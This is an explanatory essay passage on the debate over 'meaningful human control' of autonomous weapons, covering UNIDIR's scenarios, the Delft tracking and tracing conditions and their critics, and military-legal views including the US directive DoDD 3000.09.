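In June 2026, UNIDIR responded with *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). It describes military missions in two fictional wars, one between the states of Alpha and Beta and the other between Alpha and an armed group. There are 43 scenarios, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). In each one, users can set conditions such as the reliability of the intelligence or the presence of civilians to favourable, adverse or uncertain.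 A group could approve a weapon for a mission, then change the scenario so that the communications link is cut and see whether they still approve.

The collection also treats "judgement" differently from UNIDIR's 2014 paper, which described it as a more passive word than "control". Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that people often take human control to mean operating the weapon directly. They use "judgement" for the wider process that leads to the use of force, from designing the system to deciding when, how and under what conditions to use it. Users of the scenarios therefore discuss both how much control people need over identifying, selecting and engaging the target and how design, doctrine and rules of engagement help or hinder compliance with the law.

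The questions for the commander cover what she must know before deploying the weapon and while using it, what data its makers trained it on, and whether it would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon used for the same purpose. UNIDIR leaves each state to answer them based on its own weapons, doctrine and legal views, so two governments could work through the same mission and require different amounts of control. They could at least see whether they disagreed about the law, the weapon or the facts of the mission.

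## The philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions

UNIDIR's scenarios help governments find out where they disagree about control, but they don't offer a test of how much is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, had already proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their test has two necessary conditions, which apply to the weapon together with the people and rules around it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires an operator, or a decision at any particular moment.

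### The responsibility gap

The two conditions are meant to close the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Veluwenkamp (2022), another Delft philosopher, summarises the 2007 argument by Robert Sparrow that raised this problem for weapons. Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that people would normally call a war crime. He considered the designers and programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found none of these answers attractive. He also held that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

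Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp thinks meaningful human control would matter even if they were right, because it should ensure that the appropriate person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the gap seriously but thought good design might prevent it. Like Article 36, they thought that having somebody present was not enough. A government also could not solve the problem by declaring the commander responsible whatever happens, because a court might not convict her and blaming her could be unfair.

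### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the debate about free will to find out what kind of control responsibility requires. Some philosophers believe that people are responsible only if they have a special power to escape the influence of genes, upbringing and circumstances. Others think nobody has this power, so nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists reject both views and hold that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided that those actions come about in the right way. Compatibilism suits the problem of weapons because it doesn't assume that responsibility disappears whenever a person hands part of a decision to a machine.

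John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential compatibilist theory in 1998. They argued that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control depends on the mechanism, or process, that leads her to act.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead the agent to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. Drugs, brain injuries and threats can also prevent people from acting on reasons they recognise.

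The mechanism must also be the person's own. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as her method and cannot blame it for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons come from someone else.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on philosophers who argue that tools can be part of how people think and decide. On this view, when a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the mechanism includes the weapon, its software, its operators and the procedures for using it. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition for this larger mechanism, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

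### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the moral reasons that people have in the situation at hand, and to do so in a way that others can demonstrate and check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this even when several devices or layers of software separate a person from the effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room when Federer is about to win the Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The fan comes back, sees a match point, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. Play then resumes, and Federer wins. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but he doesn't know who won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

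A method of checking a target for children must pass the same kind of test:

- if children were present, the method would report them;
- if no children were present, it would not.

A program that always reported "no children" might be right about most military targets, but it would fail because its answer would never change. The system must also respond to the commander's reasons. If she would call off the strike because of the children, the weapon must not strike. If her reasons changed, its behaviour should change too.

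A system can give good results and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so the program learned to detect snow. It classified new pictures correctly until it was shown a husky in snow. They also repeat an allegation that software confused friendly with enemy tanks because most of its training pictures of enemy tanks showed cloudy skies. A munition with that fault might pass every test and then attack a friendly tank on a cloudy day. It would fail the condition because it would respond to the weather and not to the commander's intention to destroy enemy tanks.

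People can improve tracking without improving the machine. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane. The exclusion zones that Boulanin and colleagues recommend for weapons work the same way.

### Tracing

Philosophers already used "tracing" for cases in which someone is responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly by the time he crashes, but people blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

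Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to cases with many people and intelligent machines. Airline pilots normally follow their collision-avoidance system in an emergency because they have only a split second to react. A pilot cannot examine the system in that moment, so she has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will allow her to do what she ought to do. The system's designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If the system fails through no fault of hers, responsibility may trace back to somebody who built, inspected or maintained it.

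The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them because of those effects and their own role.

The tracing condition can fail even when everybody means well. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Hawley's account of the Patriot suggests something similar, since he had warned about the automatic mode years before crews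 trained to trust the system went to war.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that commanders might often fail the condition. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with a weapon that people operate;
- its ability to comply with IHL in that place, and how much extra supervision it may need;
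- whether anyone could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over;
- how well its operators or monitors have been trained.

Ordering a general to consider all this doesn't make the general able to do it, so tracing concerns training before an attack as well as blame afterwards.

### A driver who could brake and a weapon that nobody can stop

By these conditions, a person operating a weapon's controls may lack meaningful control over it, and a weapon may be under meaningful human control even though nobody can intervene.

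Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, work through a case of the first kind. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, killing the Tesla's driver. The company said he had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. He had control in the ordinary engineering sense, because he could have braked at any time and the car would have obeyed.

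Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that the car responded to only some of the driver's reasons. It would have followed his immediate intention to steer or brake, but he also intended to arrive safely. The car did not detect the lorry, and when he failed to respond to its warnings, it did not slow down and stop at the roadside. Tracing was also doubtful, because he may not have had suitable training or known how badly people supervise a machine that usually works, and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him.

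Suppose a navy launches a munition to search an area of open sea for one class of enemy warship. It runs for an hour and nobody can recall it. Engineers have tested it against merchant, fishing and hospital ships in many kinds of weather. The navy has closed the area to shipping and checked that it is empty. The commander has trained with the munition, knows its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for the result. If a fishing boat strayed into the area, the munition would ignore it. Sharkey would reject this weapon because no person chooses the target, but it could satisfy both tracking and tracing.

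The munition would track the commander's reasons only while those reasons stayed the same. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire after 20 minutes, or the warship's crew surrendered, the munition would still strike. The tracking condition is therefore a reason to keep running times short, and to provide a way to recall the weapon wherever circumstances may change, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set such limits.

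Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between those of Peter Asaro and Mark Roorda. Asaro, a philosopher, holds that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep enough control without anyone taking part at engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures will give commanders the necessary understanding. They also agree with Asaro and Sharkey that letting the robots of 2018 start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not count as meaningful control, because those robots could not follow the reasoning that the law requires.

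An attack can satisfy both conditions and still be a crime. In another of their examples, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants and she knows that she is responsible, so she has meaningful control and is guilty. A treaty that required only this kind of control would not forbid her attack, so it would still need the rest of IHL.

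### Ordering reasons and designing for them

The 2018 account leaves open which human reasons a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. In a car, the closest ("proximal") reasons are intentions to steer or brake. Plans, such as going home, are more distant ("distal"), and traffic laws and a society's values are more distant still. Distal reasons are usually more complex and formed earlier. They affect the car through proximal ones, as when a plan to go home leads to a series of turns.

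For a weapon, the closest reason might be an operator's intention to launch or cancel a strike. The commander's plan would come next, followed by the aims of the campaign and then the law.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two sample rules for conflicts:

1. Respond to a closer reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the closest.

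In their illustration, a tired driver called John wants to pass the scene of an accident without helping. His car is built to follow the legal duty to rescue, a more distant reason than his plan to go home, so it takes over the driving and stops. They don't insist on these rules, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. Other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

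On this view, automation can increase human control. A Tesla that could recognise the lorry and brake by itself would have served the driver's intention to arrive safely better than one that relied on him to brake. Sharkey, by contrast, assumes in his levels that human control falls as the machine does more.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), thought that engineers still needed general properties to build for, and proposed four. One is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains with examples from driving. Engineers already define the conditions in which an automated car is meant to work. The moral version adds boundaries, such as a ban on driving across lawns except in an emergency, and can also list matters the car should not judge, such as the passenger's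 choice of destination.

For the munition at sea, the domain might cover warships in open water and exclude ports and areas with civilian traffic. Such a domain would resemble the ICRC's limits on targets and surroundings. It would also make tracing easier, because a commander could compare her situation with a written description of where the weapon's makers expect it to behave acceptably.

### When the commander and the operator disagree

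The two sample rules give mixed results for weapons. In the example of the munition that searches a coastal district for radars, an operator watching through its camera might see an ambulance parked beside a radar and cancel the strike. Her decision conflicts with the commander's plan, which is more distant than her intention. But the legal duty to take precautions is even more distant and supports her, so the weapon should obey.

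Now suppose she sees the radar's crew eating lunch and cannot bring herself to kill them. The law permits her to attack them, and the commander wants the radar destroyed. Under the rules, the weapon should ignore her and strike, which would remove the freedom to show mercy that the ICRC wants to protect. If the rules always favoured the closest reason instead, she could spare the crew, but she could also attack something the commander had told her to leave alone.

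An armed force could avoid both results by letting any responsible person stop a strike while requiring the commander's authority to start one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would allow such a policy, since they leave the choice of rules open. But the tracking condition gives no reason to prefer it, so its supporters would have to defend it on other grounds.

A weapon's designers might set it to strike when its confidence in a target reaches 70 per cent, although the commander would want 95 per cent and doesn't know about the setting. The weapon then tracks the designers' reasons and not hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to be under meaningful control through designers, programmers or legislators, provided that their reasons are the relevant ones. They say that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question. Two governments could therefore both accept the tracking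 condition and disagree about whether this weapon meets it.

### Measuring the conditions

Testers can measure how well a weapon tracks facts if they vary the circumstances enough, for example by showing the program huskies in snow as well as on grass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will be perfect and suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Suppose software checks 100 buildings that have children inside. If it misses the children in 1% of them, it wrongly clears one building, and if it misses them in 10%, it wrongly clears ten. Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition specifies which rate, if either, would be good enough.

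Researchers have gone further in applying these conditions to cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, considers tracking satisfied when the car's behaviour agrees with people's moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, which range from obeying regulations to steering. It mentions other work that turned this idea into a formula for controlling a vehicle. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have.

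Measuring behaviour as well as feelings is sensible, because a driver who trusts a car too much may feel fully in control until it crashes. An armed force could try something similar in exercises by replaying a weapon's simulated strikes and asking commanders which ones they would have approved. This would work fairly well for identifying tanks but less well for judging proportionality, because experienced commanders may disagree, leaving the testers without a correct answer to compare with the weapon's.

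### Too little control at engagement?

As formally worded, the tracing condition is easy to satisfy. An engineer who understands a weapon and accepts blame for it could meet the condition even if the soldiers launching it understood very little. Roff and Moyes would not accept this, because they want someone at the tactical level to judge each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say elsewhere that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. If the definition included this requirement, an engineer with no influence over the launch would no longer be enough.

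Even the stronger wording would not fully fix UNIDIR's account of control spread over the chain of command, because it doesn't clearly require that person to know about a particular target or be able to stop a strike.

Tracking therefore has to provide much of the protection at engagement. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender does not respond to a reason that the law treats as decisive. Where soldiers are likely to surrender, it would fail the condition unless a supervisor could call it off. The resulting restrictions could be almost as tight as Sharkey's in a crowded city, but would be much looser around an empty stretch of sea. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness only on a "sufficient number of occasions", and a government that set this number low could approve nearly anything.

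Even a weapon that tracked human reasons perfectly could satisfy both conditions without a person making the moral choice that Amoroso and Tamburrini require.

### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Some of the most detailed criticism has come from other philosophers at Delft. Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" can mean motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

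Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict who acts on a strong desire has a motivating reason, but he lacks control because he cannot act on the good reasons he has to stop. In war, if a commander mistakes a school for a headquarters, a weapon that tracked her intentions would destroy the school, but one that tracked normative reasons would not.

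On his reading, a commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack would also no longer meet the tracking condition, because her weapon follows her intentions but not the good reasons against the attack. This would bring meaningful control closer to lawful use, which is what most campaigners and governments want from the phrase.

Veluwenkamp then raises a problem for his own reading. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. The presence of children in a building would then be a reason for the designer, the commander and the operator alike to prevent a strike. If the weapon responded to that reason, its response would not show whose control it was under, so tracking could not help identify who was responsible, although some of the account's supporters say it does.

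He considers three solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are shared in this way, but they would have to reject several widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could use tracking only to judge how the system behaves, and tracing to determine who is responsible. He prefers this last solution, and for weapons it seems to have few drawbacks. Investigators after a strike could ask separately whether the weapon responded to the right facts and who had understood it and accepted responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restated the objection in September, and added that a system may follow people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to follow their more distant ones.

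Kozlovski doubts that systems should track only good reasons. A gambling addict might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. Similarly, if a commander ordered a lawful but unwise attack, a weapon that overruled her might track good reasons better than one that obeyed, but it would be odd to say that this gave humans more control over it.

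### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski raises a further difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on which reasons count. Sometimes the reasons neither make one option better than the other nor make the two equally good. His example is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. In war, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate or punish the soldiers, and there are serious reasons for each. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give every reason a score and calculate the best response.

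He argues that the ordering of reasons by closeness relies on such scores. This seems unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters, not the distance between them. But their rules cannot help when two conflicting reasons are equally distant. For example, waiting an hour might let civilians leave a target area but expose the commander's own pilots to greater danger. Protecting the civilians and protecting the pilots are both among her general aims, so closeness doesn't determine which the weapon should favor.

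Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work, but mentions a proposal by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang argues that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. If Chang is right, there is a case for keeping a person in such decisions however accurate the machine becomes, because there would be no right answer for the machine to track until somebody had made the commitment. Article 36 reached a similar conclusion about proportionality.

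This affects tracing too, particularly when software recommends targets and an officer approves them. Kozlovski distinguishes between being open to blame for a decision, being able to explain it, and having it reflect one's own values. An officer who doesn't know why the software chose one building over another may be unable to explain the choice, and it may not reflect her values. Showing her the software's reasons would help only up to a point. If the software reported that it chose a building because of the radio traffic there, she would still not know why that outweighed the reasons for choosing another. In a 2024 work that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio himself wrote that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

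## Military lawyers on informed judgement under existing law

The Delft philosophers asked what kind of control makes somebody responsible for an attack. Many military lawyers and defence analysts think existing law comes close to an answer. That law requires people to decide, on adequate information, whether to use a particular weapon against a particular kind of target in a particular place. They say a commander who has made that decision properly does not also have to control each strike. They differ over how much the decision must cover, and some doubt that "control" is the right word.

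### Starting from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre set out this view in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Horowitz is a political scientist, and Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomous weapons in 2012.

Horowitz and Scharre took three worries from the campaigners' statements: no one might be held accountable for a strike that went wrong, people might lose their moral responsibility for killing, and a malfunctioning weapon might hit many wrong targets. They wanted a definition that dealt with these worries without condemning weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, so they looked at how people control weapons now.

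Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though he may have only seconds to decide, everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Their reason is that he combines the sensor readings with what he knows about the missile, the possible targets and the situation. The person in Article 36's example, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, has no other information to combine with that signal.

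Their other cases vary a good deal. A soldier storming a building may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian, while the commander who sent him had time to deliberate. A pilot on a planned strike relies on the lawyers and staff who approved the target. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles without asking for approval, and there the crew's control lies in setting the rules of engagement, switching the system on and watching it. Horowitz and Scharre looked for what these cases have in common and arrived at three components:

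1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

Under the second component, an operator needs enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and may rely on colleagues for part of it, as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot does. Each person is then responsible for their own part. Under the third, an operator can control a missile that nobody can recall, because she has been trained to know how it will behave in certain surroundings and where it is likely to fail, and so can choose when to fire it.

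Horowitz and Scharre used the same method against the committee that Sharkey co-founded. In 2014 the committee had demanded full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. They replied that people have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. A standard that hardly any soldier in history has met cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons.

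They left open whether meaningful control is a new legal requirement or only a principle that helps people follow existing law. They also did not settle the level at which people must exercise it, since a general who sets rules of engagement, a commander who orders one attack and an engineer who writes the software all exercise some control. In April 2015, CNAS (2015) told the CCW meeting that it was taking no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

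### What the examples leave out

A definition made to fit accepted weapons will allow those weapons, even if people have accepted some of them too easily. For example, armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them.

The examples also leave out any weapon that finds its own target and that nobody can stop. In most of them a person chooses the target, even if a computer then guides the missile. The defensive systems choose their own targets, but a crew watches them and can switch them off. The munition that searches a coastal district for radars would meet both conditions if it had no link to the commander. Horowitz and Scharre's reasoning may extend to it, but their examples do not show that it does.

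The CAPTOR submarine mine might be a better precedent, since it finds its own targets and cannot receive orders. Navies accepted it, though for use where there are almost no civilians and against targets that are nearly always military.

### The American directive

The Pentagon had adopted a similar idea as policy before this debate began in earnest. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09*, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

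Most of the duties in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) fall on people who act long before an attack. They must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions, and write its training, doctrine and tactics. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are among those exempt from this review. Horowitz and Scharre list further safeguards from the 2012 version, including tests against an adversary who adapts, limits on running time, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

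The Department of Defense directive gives much less space to the duties of the people who use the weapon. It requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive does not cover mines, although the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons.

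The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new edition missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity of the old one, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. A defence official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Lawfare also found little difference in substance, though it welcomed clearer rules on which systems need extra scrutiny.

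The standard is deliberately vague. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, American officials argued that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that computers do some tasks better than people. That is hard to dispute in general, but it leaves the standard dependent on the Pentagon's view of what is appropriate, and outsiders have no figure or condition against which to check that view. Officials could later accept a level of human involvement they thought too low in 2012 without changing the standard's wording.

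### Why Washington prefers "judgment" to "control"

The 2018 paper also explained the choice of "judgement" over "control". An operator who controls every function of a weapon might still press the button reflexively each time it recommends a strike, exercising hardly any judgement. A commander might think carefully about an attack and then let automation carry out her intention, perhaps more accurately than a gunner could. The American officials thought the word "control" directed attention to the handling of the machine, when what mattered was whether the use of force reflected the commander's intention.

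The first half of this argument is strong and agrees with what Sharkey and Hawley say about hurried approval. The second half overlooks what a commander may learn after launch. Even if she judged the attack well, she may find out five minutes later that a family has moved in next to the target, and she can stop the strike only if she still has control over the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre also keep control in their account, since their third component includes training and testing that "ensure effective control over the use of the weapon".

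American policy now uses both words. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, requires the AI systems that the security agencies adopt to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would count against a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, but on a loose reading it would be enough to monitor the results of one mission and correct the software before the next.

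### The update ordered in 2026

The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No new version appears to have become public by late October 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

Commentators want different things from the revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap, but would update the existing definitions and keep their structure. CSIS goes further and would treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The duty to allow human judgement would then presumably apply both to software that recommends targets and to the drone that strikes them. Nguyen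 and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI inside the chain of command, not with outside regulators. Congress may also want a say, since a Senate panel approved its own rules that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

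Practice may be changing faster than the directive. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", and future ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive has never guaranteed this, because it allows weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, under certain conditions.

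### Activation as the human decision

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict and former Air Force lawyer, gave the legal version of the argument in 2013, partly in an article with Jeffrey Thurnher. He separates two questions that critics often confuse, whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether somebody has used it unlawfully. Autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself. A weapon with poor sensors might be lawful to use in an empty desert but not in a town, and the person who sent it to the town would be breaking the law.

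On this account people are never truly out of the loop, because somebody decides what the weapon will treat as a target and where and when to activate it. Schmitt regards these as the decisions that the law governs. A commander who activates a weapon among soldiers and civilians, knowing that it cannot tell them apart, is responsible for an indiscriminate attack even if she did not choose any of the victims.

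Proportionality is the hardest part for Schmitt, because the value of destroying a tank changes during a battle. Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to judge military advantage by themselves in the near future. They suggested that people could set conservative limits beforehand, such as the most civilian harm the weapon may cause to destroy one tank, and adjust them as the battle changed. Article 36 rejects this because it denies that anyone can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before knowing the circumstances of the attack. Schmitt could answer that commanders already use similar general limits to decide which strikes need a higher officer's approval.

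His approach makes clear who answers for a reckless launch, but is less clear about a careful launch that goes wrong. If the commander reasonably believed that the weapon would work as intended, and it destroyed a clinic because of an undiscovered fault, she has probably broken no law. The same is true of a pilot whose bomb has a faulty fin, and Schmitt sees no reason to treat the two differently. People who worry about a responsibility gap reply that a faulty fin sends one bomb astray, whereas a software fault can recur in every copy of the weapon.

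### Moving responsibility towards development and fielding

In 2014 Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, compared autonomous weapons with soldiers. A commander cannot be certain that an infantryman will spare a civilian, but she trusts him because the army has trained and disciplined him and because officers like her have watched him. Nearly everything that would justify her trust in an autonomous weapon happens before it reaches her unit, in the work of engineers, testers, lawyers and the officials who approve it for use.

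Corn concludes that much of the responsibility for compliance has to move the same way. Those who develop and field the weapon should show that it will follow the law at least as well as a human soldier would, and be accountable for that assurance. The commander would still be responsible for using the weapon only in the circumstances they approved. It is somewhat fair to place the burden on people with laboratories and months of time, since a captain cannot examine a neural network before an attack.

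Like Roff and Moyes, Corn does not let good design replace the commander's judgement, but he leaves the commander less to judge. His scheme also depends heavily on the quality of the work done before a weapon is fielded, and recent evidence on that is mixed.

The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.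 Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had begun to apply the principles. Still, the pre-fielding process needs more staff if commanders are to rely on it, as Corn would have them do.

His scheme would be even harder to apply to weapons that keep learning. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that testers can measure a system whose software stays fixed and report its weaknesses to commanders. If the system updates itself from battlefield data, the certificate no longer describes the version in use, and the enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. Corn's reasoning suggests a fairly simple response, freezing the software before use and approving every new version, though an army in a hurry may find that hard to accept.

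### Existing law as a floor

Some lawyers would keep the phrase "meaningful human control" and use existing law to limit what it can mean. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, observed in 2016 that states could all support the phrase while one required approval of each strike, another required only a power of veto and a third required nothing beyond the original programming. She saw advantages in this vagueness, which can help states reach agreement and let the term adapt to unforeseen technology.

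But Crootof wanted existing law to set a minimum for what the vague phrase could mean. She argued that human control should add to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and should not be interpreted in a way that conflicts with them or weakens the protection they give. Suppose a treaty required an operator to approve every interception, and a city's defences then let through rockets they would otherwise have stopped, so that more civilians died even though people had more control. On Crootof's view, it would be a mistake to interpret meaningful human control as requiring this.

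Under existing law, a government also could not use human control to excuse an unlawful attack. The law gives less help with weapons that can comply with it but leave people little to do. How much human judgement it requires is also disputed. The NGO Article 36 argues that IHL already demands a fresh human judgement for each attack, but the requirement is much weaker if the decision to activate a weapon covers everything that follows.

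Crootof's concern stems from a doubt about how well people perform. Kevin Jon Heller and Lena Trabucco argued in 2022 that critics should compare autonomous weapons with real soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry and misread what they see. The Patriot and Vincennes disasters support their view of soldiers, but do not show that a machine would have done better. In the Patriot's case, the machine made the first mistake.

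### "Command" in place of "control"

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose dropping the word "control" for a different reason. They argue that the word implies a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages its every move, so it becomes less useful as robots do more and people direct them from further away.

Hepworth and colleagues take the distinction between command and control from military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders. Many Western armed forces also follow "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander tells her subordinates what she wants to achieve and why, sets limits and the level of risk she will accept, and lets them work out how. Hepworth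 and colleagues ask how far she could direct machines in the same way.

For the coastal munition, her order might state the purpose (opening a safe route for aircraft by nightfall), the class of radar, the district, the time limit and places to avoid. She would monitor progress where she could. The ICRC and SIPRI also recommend most of these limits, but she would think of them as orders to a subordinate, not settings on a tool. The purpose is hard to express as a setting. A human subordinate who learned that the aircraft had already landed safely would see that there was no longer any reason to attack, but a munition would need software that could draw the same conclusion.

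Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command, which include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, with what machines can do. They find that machines can do what several of these principles require in some roles but not in others.

The comparison with subordinates leaves out a legal difference, which also affects Corn's argument. A lieutenant who receives a lawful order still has duties of his own. He must refuse to shoot a prisoner, for example, and a court can punish him if he doesn't. When an officer delegates to him, both her duties and his protect civilians, but when she delegates to a machine, only hers do. Roff and Moyes had this sort of reason for treating weapons as tools. If "command" led officers to supervise machines as loosely as they supervise experienced soldiers, civilians would lose one layer of protection and gain nothing in its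 place. It would be safer to borrow the demand for a clear purpose and clear limits, but not the trust that officers place in experienced soldiers.

### Judgement that goes stale

All these positions rely heavily on a decision someone makes before the weapon finds its target, and the facts may change in between. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, who gave surrender, injury and the arrival of civilians as examples.

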